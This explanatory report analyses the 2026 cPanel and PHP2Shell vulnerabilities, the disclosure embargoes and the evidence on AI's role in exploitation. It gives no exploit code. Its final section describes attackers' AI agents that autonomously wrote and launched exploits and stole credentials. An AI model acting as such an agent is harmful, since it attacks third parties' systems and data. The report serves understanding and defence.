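Suppose a hosting company keeps 300 customers on one server. The operating system gives each customer a separate account, and one account normally can't read another's files. An attacker who breaks into one customer's website through an outdated plug-in therefore gets only that customer's account.

Full access to WHM means full access to every customer's account, according to webhosting.today (2026), a trade site for hosting companies. An attacker who gets in can read every database and mailbox in all 300 accounts, change any page and delete any backups stored on the server. The school loses as much as the bakery, even if it updated its own website that morning.

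Three hundred is a plausible number for a shared server but well above the average for cPanel. Its parent company, WebPros, says that 60 million domains run on cPanel and WHM. In *The cPanel Situation Is…* (2026), Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 1,052,657 servers running them. That is about 57 domains per server, though the average includes servers that hold only one company's sites.

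### From the first attempts to mass exploitation

The earliest known attempts to use the flaw date from 23 February, 64 days before the patch. Daniel Pearson, chief executive of the hosting company KnownHost, reported them after the flaw became public. There were around 30 attempts, according to Sprogis's *Nearly 9,000 Hosts Are Seeing Ransomware on Their cPanels Right Now*. Pearson told customers that in the cases he had reviewed, someone had tested whether the flaw worked and then done nothing more, according to Help Net Security's *cPanel zero-day exploited for months before patch release (CVE-2026-41940)*.

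The flaw was therefore a zero-day for about two months, but the evidence for that period comes mainly from one company. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) dates the first activity seen on the security company's monitoring network to 27 April. Other attacks may have gone unnoticed, since nobody knew what to look for.

cPanel had a chance to fix the flaw sooner. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) says that the company received two reports of a possible login flaw in April. It could not reproduce the problem from one of them, even after corresponding with the sender. The other contained more detail, and cPanel confirmed the flaw on the day it arrived, 27 April. The patch came out the following afternoon. An industry source told webhosting.today that cPanel had initially replied that nothing was wrong, which is a blunter description of much the same events. If the early attacks were as limited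 as Pearson's records suggest, the delay probably did less harm than what happened after the patch.

On 29 April the security company watchTowr published a technical analysis and a working exploit. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) warned that widespread attacks were imminent. That evening, according to a customer's account on Reddit, attackers took over a new server at the hosting company HostGator before the customer had put anything on it. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 30 April, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *cPanel security advisory (AV26-404)* (2026) confirms.

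The published exploit helped some attackers, but how much of the surge it caused is unclear. The patch had come out only a day earlier, and attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying its patch.

By 1 May, ransomware was encrypting websites' files and adding ".sorry" to their names. Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)* reports that attackers also wiped backups, which would have left some customers with no copy of their site. Other attackers defaced websites and demanded 0.1 bitcoin. A separate campaign added servers to a botnet and, according to the Indian hosting company HostMyCode, collected credentials from other accounts on the same machines. One victim reported that the attackers had used the server to attack others, so the harm also reached people with no connection to cPanel.

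At least one attacker chose particular targets. Researchers at Ctrl-Alt-Intel found the attacker using the public exploit against government and military bodies in the Philippines and Laos, along with a few hosting companies and IT contractors elsewhere. According to webhosting.today, the same attacker had stolen 4.37 GB of files from a Chinese railway organisation in a separate operation in March. Some later reports attribute too much to the cPanel campaign. *Threat Actor Mr_Rot13 Actively Exploits CVE-2026-41940 for Backdoor Deployment* (2026), by the Chinese security research team XLab, says the attackers used the flaw to steal those files from Southeast Asian institutions.

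### What the counts measure

Published counts range from 282 to 1.5 million, mostly because they measure different things:

| Count | What it measures | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 million | cPanel installations listed by a search engine for internet-connected devices | Rapid7 |
| 1,052,657 | Servers running cPanel or WHM | Censys |
| About 650,000 | Internet addresses with a reachable cPanel or WHM | Shadowserver |
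| 44,000 | Addresses of cPanel servers seen attacking decoys by 30 April | Shadowserver |
| 15,448 | cPanel and WHM servers classed as malicious on 1 May | Censys, using GreyNoise data |
| 7,135 | cPanel and WHM servers publicly showing ".sorry" files | Censys |
| 282 | Addresses linked to attacks on the flaw, 27 April to 4 May | CrowdSec |

The three largest numbers count exposed servers and don't show how many were vulnerable. Most cPanel servers don't reveal their exact version, so scans can't reliably tell a patched server from an unpatched one, as Censys' *April 30 Advisory* (2026) explains.

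This probably explains why two claims seem to contradict each other. In early May, Techzine reported that more than 550,000 servers were still potentially vulnerable and that the number had hardly changed for several days. Around the same time, cPanel said that over 98% of servers had an updated version. If cPanel is right, only about 21,000 of the servers in Censys' count still needed the patch. cPanel has an interest in reporting a high figure and doesn't explain how it calculated this one. But the 550,000 figure probably didn't measure patching, since it hardly changed during an emergency update.

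The 44,000 figure became the best known, partly through headlines such as SecurityWeek's *Over 40,000 Servers Compromised in Ongoing cPanel Exploitation*. Shadowserver had counted the addresses that attacked its decoy systems and called them "likely compromised". cPanel servers don't normally attack other systems, so these attacks are good evidence of a takeover, but the count misses servers that attackers broke into and didn't use to attack others.

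Shadowserver's count fell to 3,540 on 3 May and to about 2,000 a day later, a decline that webhosting.today attributes to patching. But a server would also disappear from the count if an attacker who still had access stopped using it to attack others, so the decline doesn't show that the owners of 42,000 servers had recovered them.

Censys' count of malicious cPanel servers jumped from 146 on 30 April to 15,448 on 1 May. According to webhosting.today, these were 80% of all the malicious servers GreyNoise was tracking. But in Censys' figures, they made up 80% of that day's increase in malicious servers and about 15% of the total.

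The ransomware count is the strongest evidence of damage. It is a minimum, because Censys could see the renamed files only on servers that displayed their file lists publicly. At 57 domains per server, 7,135 servers would host about 400,000 domains. Nobody has checked whether these servers were typical or whether the ransomware reached every site on them, and nobody has published a count of the customers harmed.

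### Hosts lock their own customers out

cPanel published its warning on 28 April about four hours before the patch. KnownHost immediately blocked access to the cPanel and WHM login pages across its network, and other hosting companies, including Namecheap, InMotion and HostPapa, took similar measures. The block kept attackers out, but customers couldn't use their control panels either. The bakery's website would have stayed online, but its owner could not have signed in to add an email address or restore a backup.

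Official advice sometimes went further. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in cPanel* (2026) told administrators who couldn't update immediately to consider restricting several connections, including those for webmail, or stopping some cPanel services. Some customers may therefore also have lost the ability to read email in a browser. Cloudmate's *Security Advisory for WHM/cPanel Users* (2026), a hosting company's notice to its customers, announced a forced password reset for everyone on its platform. Nobody seems to have measured how many people these precautions affected or for how long. Losing a control panel for a few hours is much better than being hit by ransomware, although the customers had no say in the decision.

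Customers on shared hosting also had no patching to do. Shared hosting exposes hundreds of customers to the same flaw, but one competent administrator at the hosting company can patch it for all of them. In *Urgent Security Update for cPanel VPS/DS (CVE-2026-41940)* (2026), Namecheap told customers who managed their own servers to install the update themselves. Censys found that nine companies ran nearly half of all cPanel servers, so a few firms could quickly protect a very large number of sites. cPanel also automated many updates, including some for versions it no longer supported. React2Shell, by contrast, was still unpatched on thousands of servers almost a year after the fix was released.

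Cleaning up was harder. cPanel's first tool for detecting break-ins produced many false alarms, so companies that had used it early had to run it again. If they found signs of a break-in, the safest course was to rebuild the server from clean backups. The website webhosting.today advised treating any server reachable between 23 February and 28 April as potentially compromised. A customer such as a school can check its website for strange pages but can't inspect the rest of the server, so it has to trust that its hosting company looked carefully.

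### When one customer can reach another

In August 2026 cPanel patched CVE-2026-58048, a flaw in how it managed databases. To exploit it, an attacker needed a valid customer account with access to the database feature. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in cPanel & WHM* (2026) warned that the attacker could then access and change other customers' databases on the same server. In some configurations the attacker might also take over the operating system. The flaw scored 9.4, compared with 9.8 for the April flaw, even though an outsider could not use it directly.

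The Hacker News (2026) points out that the danger depends on who shares the server. The flaw may matter little if one company owns every account, but if the hosting company sells accounts to strangers, any of them could be an attacker. Criminals can also buy or steal an honest customer's login.

Suppose each account has a 1% chance of being in the wrong hands, independently of the others. The 1% is invented for illustration. On a server with ten accounts, the chance that at least one is in the wrong hands is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 300 accounts it is

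1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95,

or about 95%. The school's data is then only as safe as the least careful of its 299 neighbours, and the school doesn't know who they are.

CISA had recorded no exploitation of this flaw as of 4 August and judged that attackers could not readily automate its exploitation. Hosting companies that couldn't patch at once could turn off the database feature for customers. Existing databases would keep working, but customers could not add or remove any.

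Attackers had already exploited a similar weakness in May. According to webhosting.today, a flaw in a cPanel plug-in for the LiteSpeed web server (CVE-2026-48172) let any logged-in customer take control of the whole machine, and attacks began within hours of its disclosure on 21 May. The Hacker News' *Critical cPanel Flaw Could Let One Hosting Customer Take Root Control* (2026) describes a flaw in cPanel itself from late August, and its *New cPanel Flaw Lets a Hosting Account Run Code as Root* (2026) covers three more from September, including one that let a customer alter other customers' databases. In December, Acronis, which makes backup software, confirmed targeted attacks through its cPanel plug-in, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Target Acronis Backup Plugin for cPanel and WHM* (2026). A hosting company can therefore expose its customers through an add-on even if it keeps cPanel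 fully up to date.

### Evidence of AI use

There is no public evidence that anyone used AI to find or exploit CVE-2026-41940 or CVE-2026-58048. The cPanel case shows how harm spreads through shared hosting, but not what AI contributes to break-ins. Attackers didn't need AI to write an exploit once watchTowr had published a working one.

XLab did judge that a program one group installed after breaking in was "most likely" AI-generated, based on the style of the program's text messages. This evidence is as weak as the similar evidence researchers had for the Shai-Hulud worm. The group also appears to have been active since at least 2022, so it had operated for years with other tools.

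The clearest signs of AI use come from defenders. After the April attacks, cPanel said it was adding resources, including AI tools, to its security reviews. Its August release also dealt with a flaw in Exim, a mail server program. Exim's notices about that flaw and a related one name no researcher and instead credit the "unnamed and uncredited authors" whose works went into "the training corpus", which suggests that a language model found the flaws. cPanel credits the discovery of CVE-2026-58048 to a named researcher, Vincent55 Yang.

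## PHP2Shell, 2026

Many websites use the programming language PHP to generate their pages. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released emergency patches for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. Security researchers had used AI models to develop working attacks from a weakness that PHP's developers had known about since 2024. Governments and news organisations took websites offline as a precaution, and five days after the patches were released, these shutdowns were still the main known harm to the public.

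### What "70% of websites" measures

PHP runs WordPress, the most popular system for building websites, as well as Joomla, Drupal and the software behind Wikipedia. According to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the security company Wiz's account of the flaws, PHP powers 70% of all websites. Headlines soon applied this figure to the flaws themselves. The headline of CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*, for example, described a bug "affecting 70% of the world's websites". *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) more carefully attributed the figure for sites running PHP to "some estimates" and linked to W3Techs, which surveys the technologies websites use.

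The 70% figure is the share of sites that use PHP. On 20 October it was also a reasonable upper bound on the share of sites with the faulty code, because nearly every PHP version since 5.4 (2012) had at least one of the flaws. But attackers could use the flaws only under certain conditions, and some hosting companies already had protections. Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, told customers of one large hosting service that they did not need to act. The number of vulnerable sites probably fell quickly once the patches came out, since one update can fix a server that holds hundreds of sites. A count of compromised sites would have to start from confirmed break-ins, of which there were hardly any by late October.

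Old versions were a bigger problem because the official patch covered only PHP 8.2 to 8.5. Jardim roughly estimates that half of all PHP websites run something older. If that is right, about a third of the world's websites could not simply install the patch. Their owners had to upgrade to a newer version of PHP, which can break a site, or hope that a hosting company or Linux distributor would patch the old one.

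Some owners may also have updated WordPress without updating PHP. Cross (2026), in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress sites, had confirmed that updating WordPress did not fix the PHP underneath it. A shop owner could see that WordPress was up to date and still have a vulnerable server.

### What the flaws allowed

Both flaws were in how PHP handles memory, where a server keeps data while it answers requests. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under the right conditions, an outsider could use the flaws to run commands on the server without signing in. The Foundation is a non-profit that pays developers to work on the language.

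Wiz also showed that an attacker could read parts of the server's memory, which might hold passwords, keys, certificates and data from other people's visits. The attacker could in principle have read the password of a resident who had just signed in to a council's website.

The flaws were in PHP itself, so a site was exposed even if its own code was perfect. Wiz's researchers took over test copies of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, which they chose only as examples. The faulty parts of PHP handle nearly every request a server receives, so the flaws were serious and hard to fix without breaking other software.

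### From first signs to patch

The following sequence of events comes from the PHP Foundation's account, news reports and *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* by Calif, the security company that first reported a working attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | A user reports a seemingly harmless memory problem to the PHP project |
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs that the problem could be dangerous |
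| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins an AI-assisted audit of PHP |
| 1 August | Calif finds a flaw it can build into an attack |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI each report the underlying fault to PHP |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to exploit it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE numbers leak |
| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif publishes a demonstration video by mistake |
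| 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |

In 2004 Stefan Esser, who now works with Calif, found a related memory flaw in PHP and considered the exploit too dangerous to publish. The 2020 report drew little attention. In 2024 the French security company Quarkslab did PHP's first external audit in years. While fixing one of the flaws Quarkslab found, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed signs of the larger problem. Someone suggested how an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a way to do so, and the security team had other flaws to deal with whose effects were clear. The team worked on several possible fixes for months without choosing one.

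### What AI did and what people did

*Patch the Planet* states that Calif found a critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz discovered both flaws independently. OpenAI's programme of the same name gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true, but it is hard to know what attackers had found and kept secret. The claim also omits the developer who had noticed the underlying fault two years earlier.

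Calif gives its own researchers more of the credit. They did not expect to find anything critical, because "everyone and every lab" had already audited PHP with AI. The Foundation had scanned it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Calif's breakthrough came within days, after its researchers asked the model questions based on Esser's earlier work. A person who had studied PHP's memory handling 22 years before therefore seems to have made the difference between this audit and the others, though Calif did not test whether the model would have made the breakthrough without those questions.

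Wiz credits AI mainly with making the attack work. Its researchers describe the task as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", because an attacker had to combine several faults and adapt the result to each target through repeated testing. With AI, they produced working exploits for several applications in hours. Tzadik and colleagues don't say how long they would have needed without AI, and Wiz sells security products, so it had some reason to exaggerate the discovery's importance. But the claim is plausible, because AI models can test and debug quickly and continuously.

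PHP's own developers wrote the patches. They used AI to check incoming reports and group those with the same cause, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

AI's main contribution was therefore to prove that an already known memory problem in PHP could be used to take over a server. After Calif supplied that proof on 11 August, the repair became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security.

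OpenAI's report on the same day may not have been fully independent of Calif's, since Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme. Wiz's independent discovery is stronger evidence that any skilled team with a good model could by then find the exploit. It also meant that the exploit might not stay secret even if everyone who knew about it kept quiet.

### The leak

The participants kept the flaws secret for ten weeks. Then, on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate on forums and social media. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the posts gave the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2, but no technical details.

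The PHP project did not publish the patches that afternoon because Linux distributors, which deliver PHP to many servers, were still preparing their versions, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Instead, the project brought the release forward from 22 to 21 October. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against real targets. The company deleted it, but copies had already spread.

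The Hacker News gives the release time as about 14:00 UTC the next day, some 23 hours after the leak. During those hours, website owners knew that PHP had a serious flaw but had no fix to install. The false score made the flaw look worse than it was, and the false release time would have made it harder to schedule staff.

*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the patches came out. The AI-written tools that watchTowr saw attackers try in the first day did not work. The sightings from before the patches do not alone make PHP2Shell a zero-day, because an attempt against a decoy server is not a break-in.

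### Websites taken offline

According to Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026), website operators in several countries, including government agencies and media organisations, deliberately took their sites down on 21 October. Popular AI points out that the downtime did not show that anyone had hacked those sites. Krazit adds that many operators took their sites down before the patches were available. The affected services included the 32 in Britain and the French and Finnish government sites mentioned earlier.

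The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre took its own website offline, Cross reports. This was in line with its British counterpart's recommendation, but many people would look to a cyber security agency's website for advice during such an emergency.

Whether a shutdown was sensible depended on a probability that nobody knew. Suppose that a day offline costs a council £2,000 and a break-in would cost it £400,000. Both figures are invented for illustration. Going offline then makes financial sense if the chance of a break-in that day is above

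£2,000 / £400,000 = 0.5%.

The cPanel attacks that spring gave officials reason to fear a higher rate of compromise. Within two days of the cPanel patch, Shadowserver had counted 44,000 cPanel addresses as likely compromised, or roughly 4% of the servers in Censys' count. An official who expected a similar rate from PHP2Shell would have been right to disconnect a site that held personal data. The case for disconnecting a page of bin collection days was much weaker, unless the same server also held more sensitive data.

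This calculation covers only the council's costs. Residents who could not pay a fine or submit a form that day were also affected, and they had no say in the decision. Nobody has published a total for the services lost or the people affected. Most of the known outages were probably brief, as in Britain, and for most people a day's delay is easier to bear than the theft of their data, though it could matter more to someone facing a deadline.

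Before the announcement, Wiz and its partners worked with companies including Automattic (which owns WordPress.com), Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft to prepare protections for customers who could not patch immediately. Customers of a small hosting company outside this group might have depended on an administrator who first heard of the flaws from a forum post with the wrong severity score. The embargo therefore gave many sites a head start, but how much an owner benefited depended on which companies the site already used.

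### Attacks by 26 October

The mass compromise that many people expected had not happened by 26 October, five days after the patch. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October, but withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported this and similar reassessments. Jake Knott of watchTowr said reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was not happening.

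The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab's decoy servers and monitored addresses had recorded more than 50,000 requests aimed at the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. More than 5,100 of those requests came in a single hour on the morning of 26 October. By then 171 of the addresses had moved from probing to sending attack code. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs took this as a sign that someone believed they had a working exploit, but warned that a large number of attempts did not mean a mass attack had succeeded.

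Two other findings show that the danger was real:

- Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers. Karimi had deliberately set these up in a way that favoured attackers, so the result shows that the attacks could work but not that they would work on most websites.
- Trail of Bits, a security company, had built an exploit that it did not release. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, said that it worked on ordinary server configurations under normal load.

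Skilled defenders could therefore attack ordinary servers, while the observed attackers had succeeded only against unusually easy ones. This is probably because the exploit had to be adapted to each target, which had also limited attacks through Log4Shell. Wiz's researchers adapted the exploit in hours with the help of AI, but by 26 October attackers had apparently not managed to do so reliably.

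PHP2Shell had a slow start compared with earlier cases. Attackers had taken over thousands of cPanel servers within two days of the patch, and after nine days researchers knew of more than 50 organisations compromised through React2Shell. But five days is too short to judge the total harm. React2Keys, the largest known campaign to exploit React2Shell, took place eleven months after that flaw was patched. Quiet data theft may also go unnoticed for a long time. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expected attackers to find new ways to use the PHP flaws for many months.

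According to Wiz, PHP's October patch removed every variant of the underlying problem that Wiz had studied. Two days later, PHP's developers warned of another flaw that could let an attacker run code. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) explains that the flaw affected only websites with an unusual configuration. The developers considered an attack unlikely, recommended a temporary change to the settings, and left the repair for a routine release. In a later notice, reported by The Hacker News, they said the coming update would fix critical flaws that depended on uncommon setups.

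In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a flaw that could again let attackers run code on a server. The flaw's existence is not evidence that anyone has exploited it, though its name suggests a second PHP2Shell. The immediate effect for server owners was another update to install. Log4j and React users had also needed further updates, because a famous flaw attracts researchers, who then find related ones.

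### Did the embargo work?

The PHP Foundation wrote that coordinated disclosure "worked well until 2 days ahead of the targeted release date". There is a good case for this view. PHP's developers, three groups of researchers and several large technology companies kept the secret from 11 August to 20 October. The leak exposed the CVE numbers but not the technical details, and the patches were nearly ready by then. The project had to release only one day early, and no one has shown that the leak led to a break-in.

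Krazit is more critical. He writes that the process was in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but that it broke down "at the moment of truth". The companies had wanted to publish the flaws and the patches together because they knew how quickly modern AI could produce an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw. Instead, owners heard about the flaws almost a day before they could install the patches, and Calif, one of the companies that had found the flaws, made matters worse with its video.

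The two views are based on different aims for the embargo. It largely kept a working exploit from attackers until the patches were ready, but it failed to get the warning and the patch to ordinary site owners at the same time, which probably caused many of the early shutdowns. Some sites would have gone offline anyway while their staff installed the update, but they could have done so for an hour or two at a time they chose.

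A smaller group might have kept the secret for two more days, but it couldn't have prepared as many protections. Each additional hosting company or firewall provider protected more customers but also added people who might accidentally reveal the secret. The participants also couldn't wait indefinitely, because three teams had reported the same fault within two weeks and an attacker could have found it next.

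OpenAI drew on the case for a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the plan leaves maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first. This seems right in principle, since they know best who distributes their software. But it also gives a very small team a difficult decision about which companies to trust during an emergency repair. One case is not enough to tell whether embargoes in general can survive AI.

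### A "structural failure"

The embargo began in August 2026, but the PHP security team had the chance to prevent the emergency from 2024 onward. The Foundation has been unusually open about why that didn't happen.

The team had drawn up several repairs, each with a serious drawback. One would have broken some existing PHP programs, and another would have created a new way to knock servers offline. A third would have required changes to many extensions, add-ons that outside programmers maintain, and the team thought it impossible to coordinate all those changes. The team decided by consensus, and its members feared releasing the wrong repair. Few developers understood that part of PHP well enough to help, and those who did had many other duties. Work stopped and restarted for months.

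The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources. Calif gives a simpler explanation, that nobody fixed the flaw because nobody had proved that attackers could exploit it. The two accounts are compatible, because each fix had definite drawbacks that would have brought immediate complaints, while the danger of doing nothing was only theoretical. A group that needs everyone's agreement will easily put off such a choice, and here the delay left the flaw on millions of servers.

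PHP released its patches 71 days after Calif's report, which shows that a repair had been technically possible, but not that the team could have finished it in 2024. Several people worked on the problem full time in 2026, eventually through weekends and around the clock, which the Foundation says would have been impossible without its funding. An earlier repair could at least have gone out as an ordinary update, without rumours or emergency shutdowns, although many owners would probably have been slow to install it.

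Most of the extra staff had also joined recently. The Foundation created a separate security team in May 2026 to work alongside PHP's existing one. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to help handle reports, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make PHP harder to attack. Volker Dusch, the Foundation's "AI Security Engineer in Residence", improved communication between the Foundation and the older team.

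While the security team was preparing the PHP2Shell patch, its most important in years, it also had other work. Between 1 July and mid-October, it published 15 CVEs and checked over 100 reports that led nowhere, about one a day. These reports were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something that nobody could reproduce. The Foundation attributes the growing number of reports to AI-assisted research. The team could not ignore AI-assisted reports, because the same kind of research had shown how dangerous the memory fault was.

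Constantin reports that the Foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for more of its security work, which gives it a reason to blame a lack of money. But the Foundation also admitted a fault that more money would not necessarily have corrected, which makes its account more convincing. Extra developers could have tested the competing fixes sooner, but under the old rules everyone would still have had to agree on one. The security team has begun to change those rules so that a majority can decide.

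## AI and the speed of mass exploitation

By late October 2026, attackers with AI-written tools had mostly failed to exploit the PHP flaws. Three weeks later, Google reported finding an AI system that attacked newly patched software with nobody directing it. There is now fairly good evidence that AI shortens the time needed to build an attack, but much weaker evidence that it has made attacks on shared software wider or less selective than they would otherwise have been.

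### From disclosure to the first attack

Researchers often measure speed by time to exploitation, the time between a vulnerability's public disclosure and the first known attack that uses it. The website Live in the Future puts the figure at 44 days in 2025, down 94% in five years, which implies about two years at the start of that period. The average can fall without attackers getting faster, so figures like these should be treated with caution.

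The average time to exploitation covers only flaws that attackers have used, and they use very few. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The measured time also runs until somebody notices an attack, possibly weeks after it began. If security companies set up more decoy servers, they will notice attacks sooner and the measured time will shrink. A study that counts zero-days as taking no time will report a much lower average than one that leaves them out.

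Including recent flaws can also bias the average time to exploitation downward. Suppose attackers consistently begin exploiting half of the flaws they use 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 700 days. The average for flaws disclosed five years ago would be 355 days. For flaws disclosed in the past few months, attackers would so far have exploited only the first half, so the average would be 10 days. The time to exploitation would seem to have fallen by 97%, even though attackers' behavior had not changed.

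The best-known cases don't show much acceleration either, because attackers were already fast. They were scanning for Log4Shell within hours in 2021, and AI could hardly have improved on that. In February 2026 the first attackers took up to four days to exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and five more groups followed within a week of the disclosure. AI could make a bigger difference to flaws that attackers used to leave alone because adapting an exploit to each product took too much skilled work.

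### What attackers exploited in 2025 and 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 127 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The table converts these totals, and the breakdowns from Markovic and from Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), into monthly averages.

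| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | About 8 | About 11 |
| Flaws first exploited after a patch was available | About 3 | About 7 |
| Flaws Google rates high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Flaws with any other rating | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that already had a patch, and suggests attackers may be using AI to learn from patches and public announcements. By these averages, those flaws account for only slightly more than half of it. The rise in zero-days also depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22. If the 2026 average includes that month, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, not much higher than in 2025.

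Flaws rated high risk account for all of the growth. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior Google analyst quoted by Greig, says attackers can usually exploit such flaws reliably and on a wide scale. These flaws are the best suited to mass exploitation, so the increase puts bystanders at greater risk. But if AI were already making lesser flaws worth attacking, the bottom row of the table should have grown too. Either AI has not had this effect yet or nobody has noticed it, which is possible because attacks on obscure products are the least likely to be discovered.

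The table counts each vulnerability equally, however many victims it had, so a flaw that spies used against one ministry counts as much as the cPanel flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group also acknowledges that its zero-day figures cover only the exploitation it tracks. The data therefore can't show whether the typical attack now reaches more people.

Attackers also had more flaws to choose from. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. AI probably contributed, but nobody knows how much, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found allowed an attacker to run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers using AI to look for flaws in important systems.

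Some of the rise in attacks may be a side effect of defenders' use of AI. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron found the BeyondTrust flaw, and criminals and spies began using it only after its disclosure. If nobody had looked for the flaw, it might have stayed unknown for years, or an attacker might have found it first. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

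### AI agents in real attacks

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had built a working zero-day exploit with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) explains that the exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool. The group planned to use it for mass exploitation, but its own mistakes probably hindered the plan. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they released a patch.

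In September, Google disclosed an attack that did reach its victims. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and launched a much larger theft from there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, traced the campaign. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some prepared instructions to set up agents that stole thousands of third-party credentials. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours in all, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

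A person made the first break-in and set the goal, and the agents then worked through problems without an operator. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers thought the case mattered because of how quickly and independently the agents combined existing techniques.

Mass theft within hours did not require AI, though. The group UAT-10608 broke into hundreds of hosts vulnerable to React2Shell within a day, apparently with ordinary scripts. AI probably saved time mainly in preparing the six-hour attack. ITPro notes that this speed and scale usually take a larger, better-resourced group. To measure how much time AI saved, we would need to know how long the same attacker would have taken without it.

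The attacker used the cloud systems of an organisation that was itself a victim, so the attacks appeared to come from that organisation's addresses. Anyone who blocked or reported those addresses would have been acting against another victim.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a case closer to ordinary mass exploitation. In late August, attackers began using two flaws in PaperCut's print management software before there was a patch. Within a day of the disclosure, researchers at the security company Huntress and elsewhere had used language models to produce working exploits. Another campaign, tracked by GreyNoise, began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe that these attackers also built their exploits with language models. This is the best public example of AI possibly making a mass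 attack happen sooner, although other attackers had already exploited the flaws before the disclosure.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its most widely reported case on 16 November. Its researchers had found a system called exploit_agent on a server the operator had left open to the internet. The system connected several AI models, produced attacks on popular web applications soon after their developers released patches, and then launched the attacks itself. The server also held data stolen from victims, which is good evidence that somebody had used the system on real targets.

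Google has not said how many organisations the attacker broke into (Matthews, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, 2026). A Russian comment on the server called the system a "pilot" (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026), so Google may have caught an early trial.

Accounts differ on how much the AI did. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion, but quotes Google as claiming only that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held tools for use after a break-in, which a person may have run. Somebody had certainly built the system and given it access to the AI models. Google's claim that the attack was the first covers only what its own researchers have seen, and Happe and colleagues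 date an earlier ransomware operation, run entirely by a language model, to July.

The attacker seems to have been fairly selective. The stolen data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, whereas the React2Keys attacker took whatever was vulnerable. But a less selective attacker could easily use a system that can attack any site running a popular application. Google thinks attackers are highly likely to keep using such systems around the world.

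For now, these tools leave obvious traces, which makes them easier to catch, and some of the exploits they write do not work. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws appeared within days of the patches. Most, probably written by AI, did not work, but defenders still had to spend time finding that out.

Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* argues that criminals can tolerate such mistakes because the damage falls on somebody else's network. Attackers have automated their work for decades, as the blog acknowledges, but they can now also delegate judgment to a machine, which is a good reason to expect less selective attacks. Criminals can let the AI try everything because, unlike companies testing their own systems, they don't have to worry about it breaking something.

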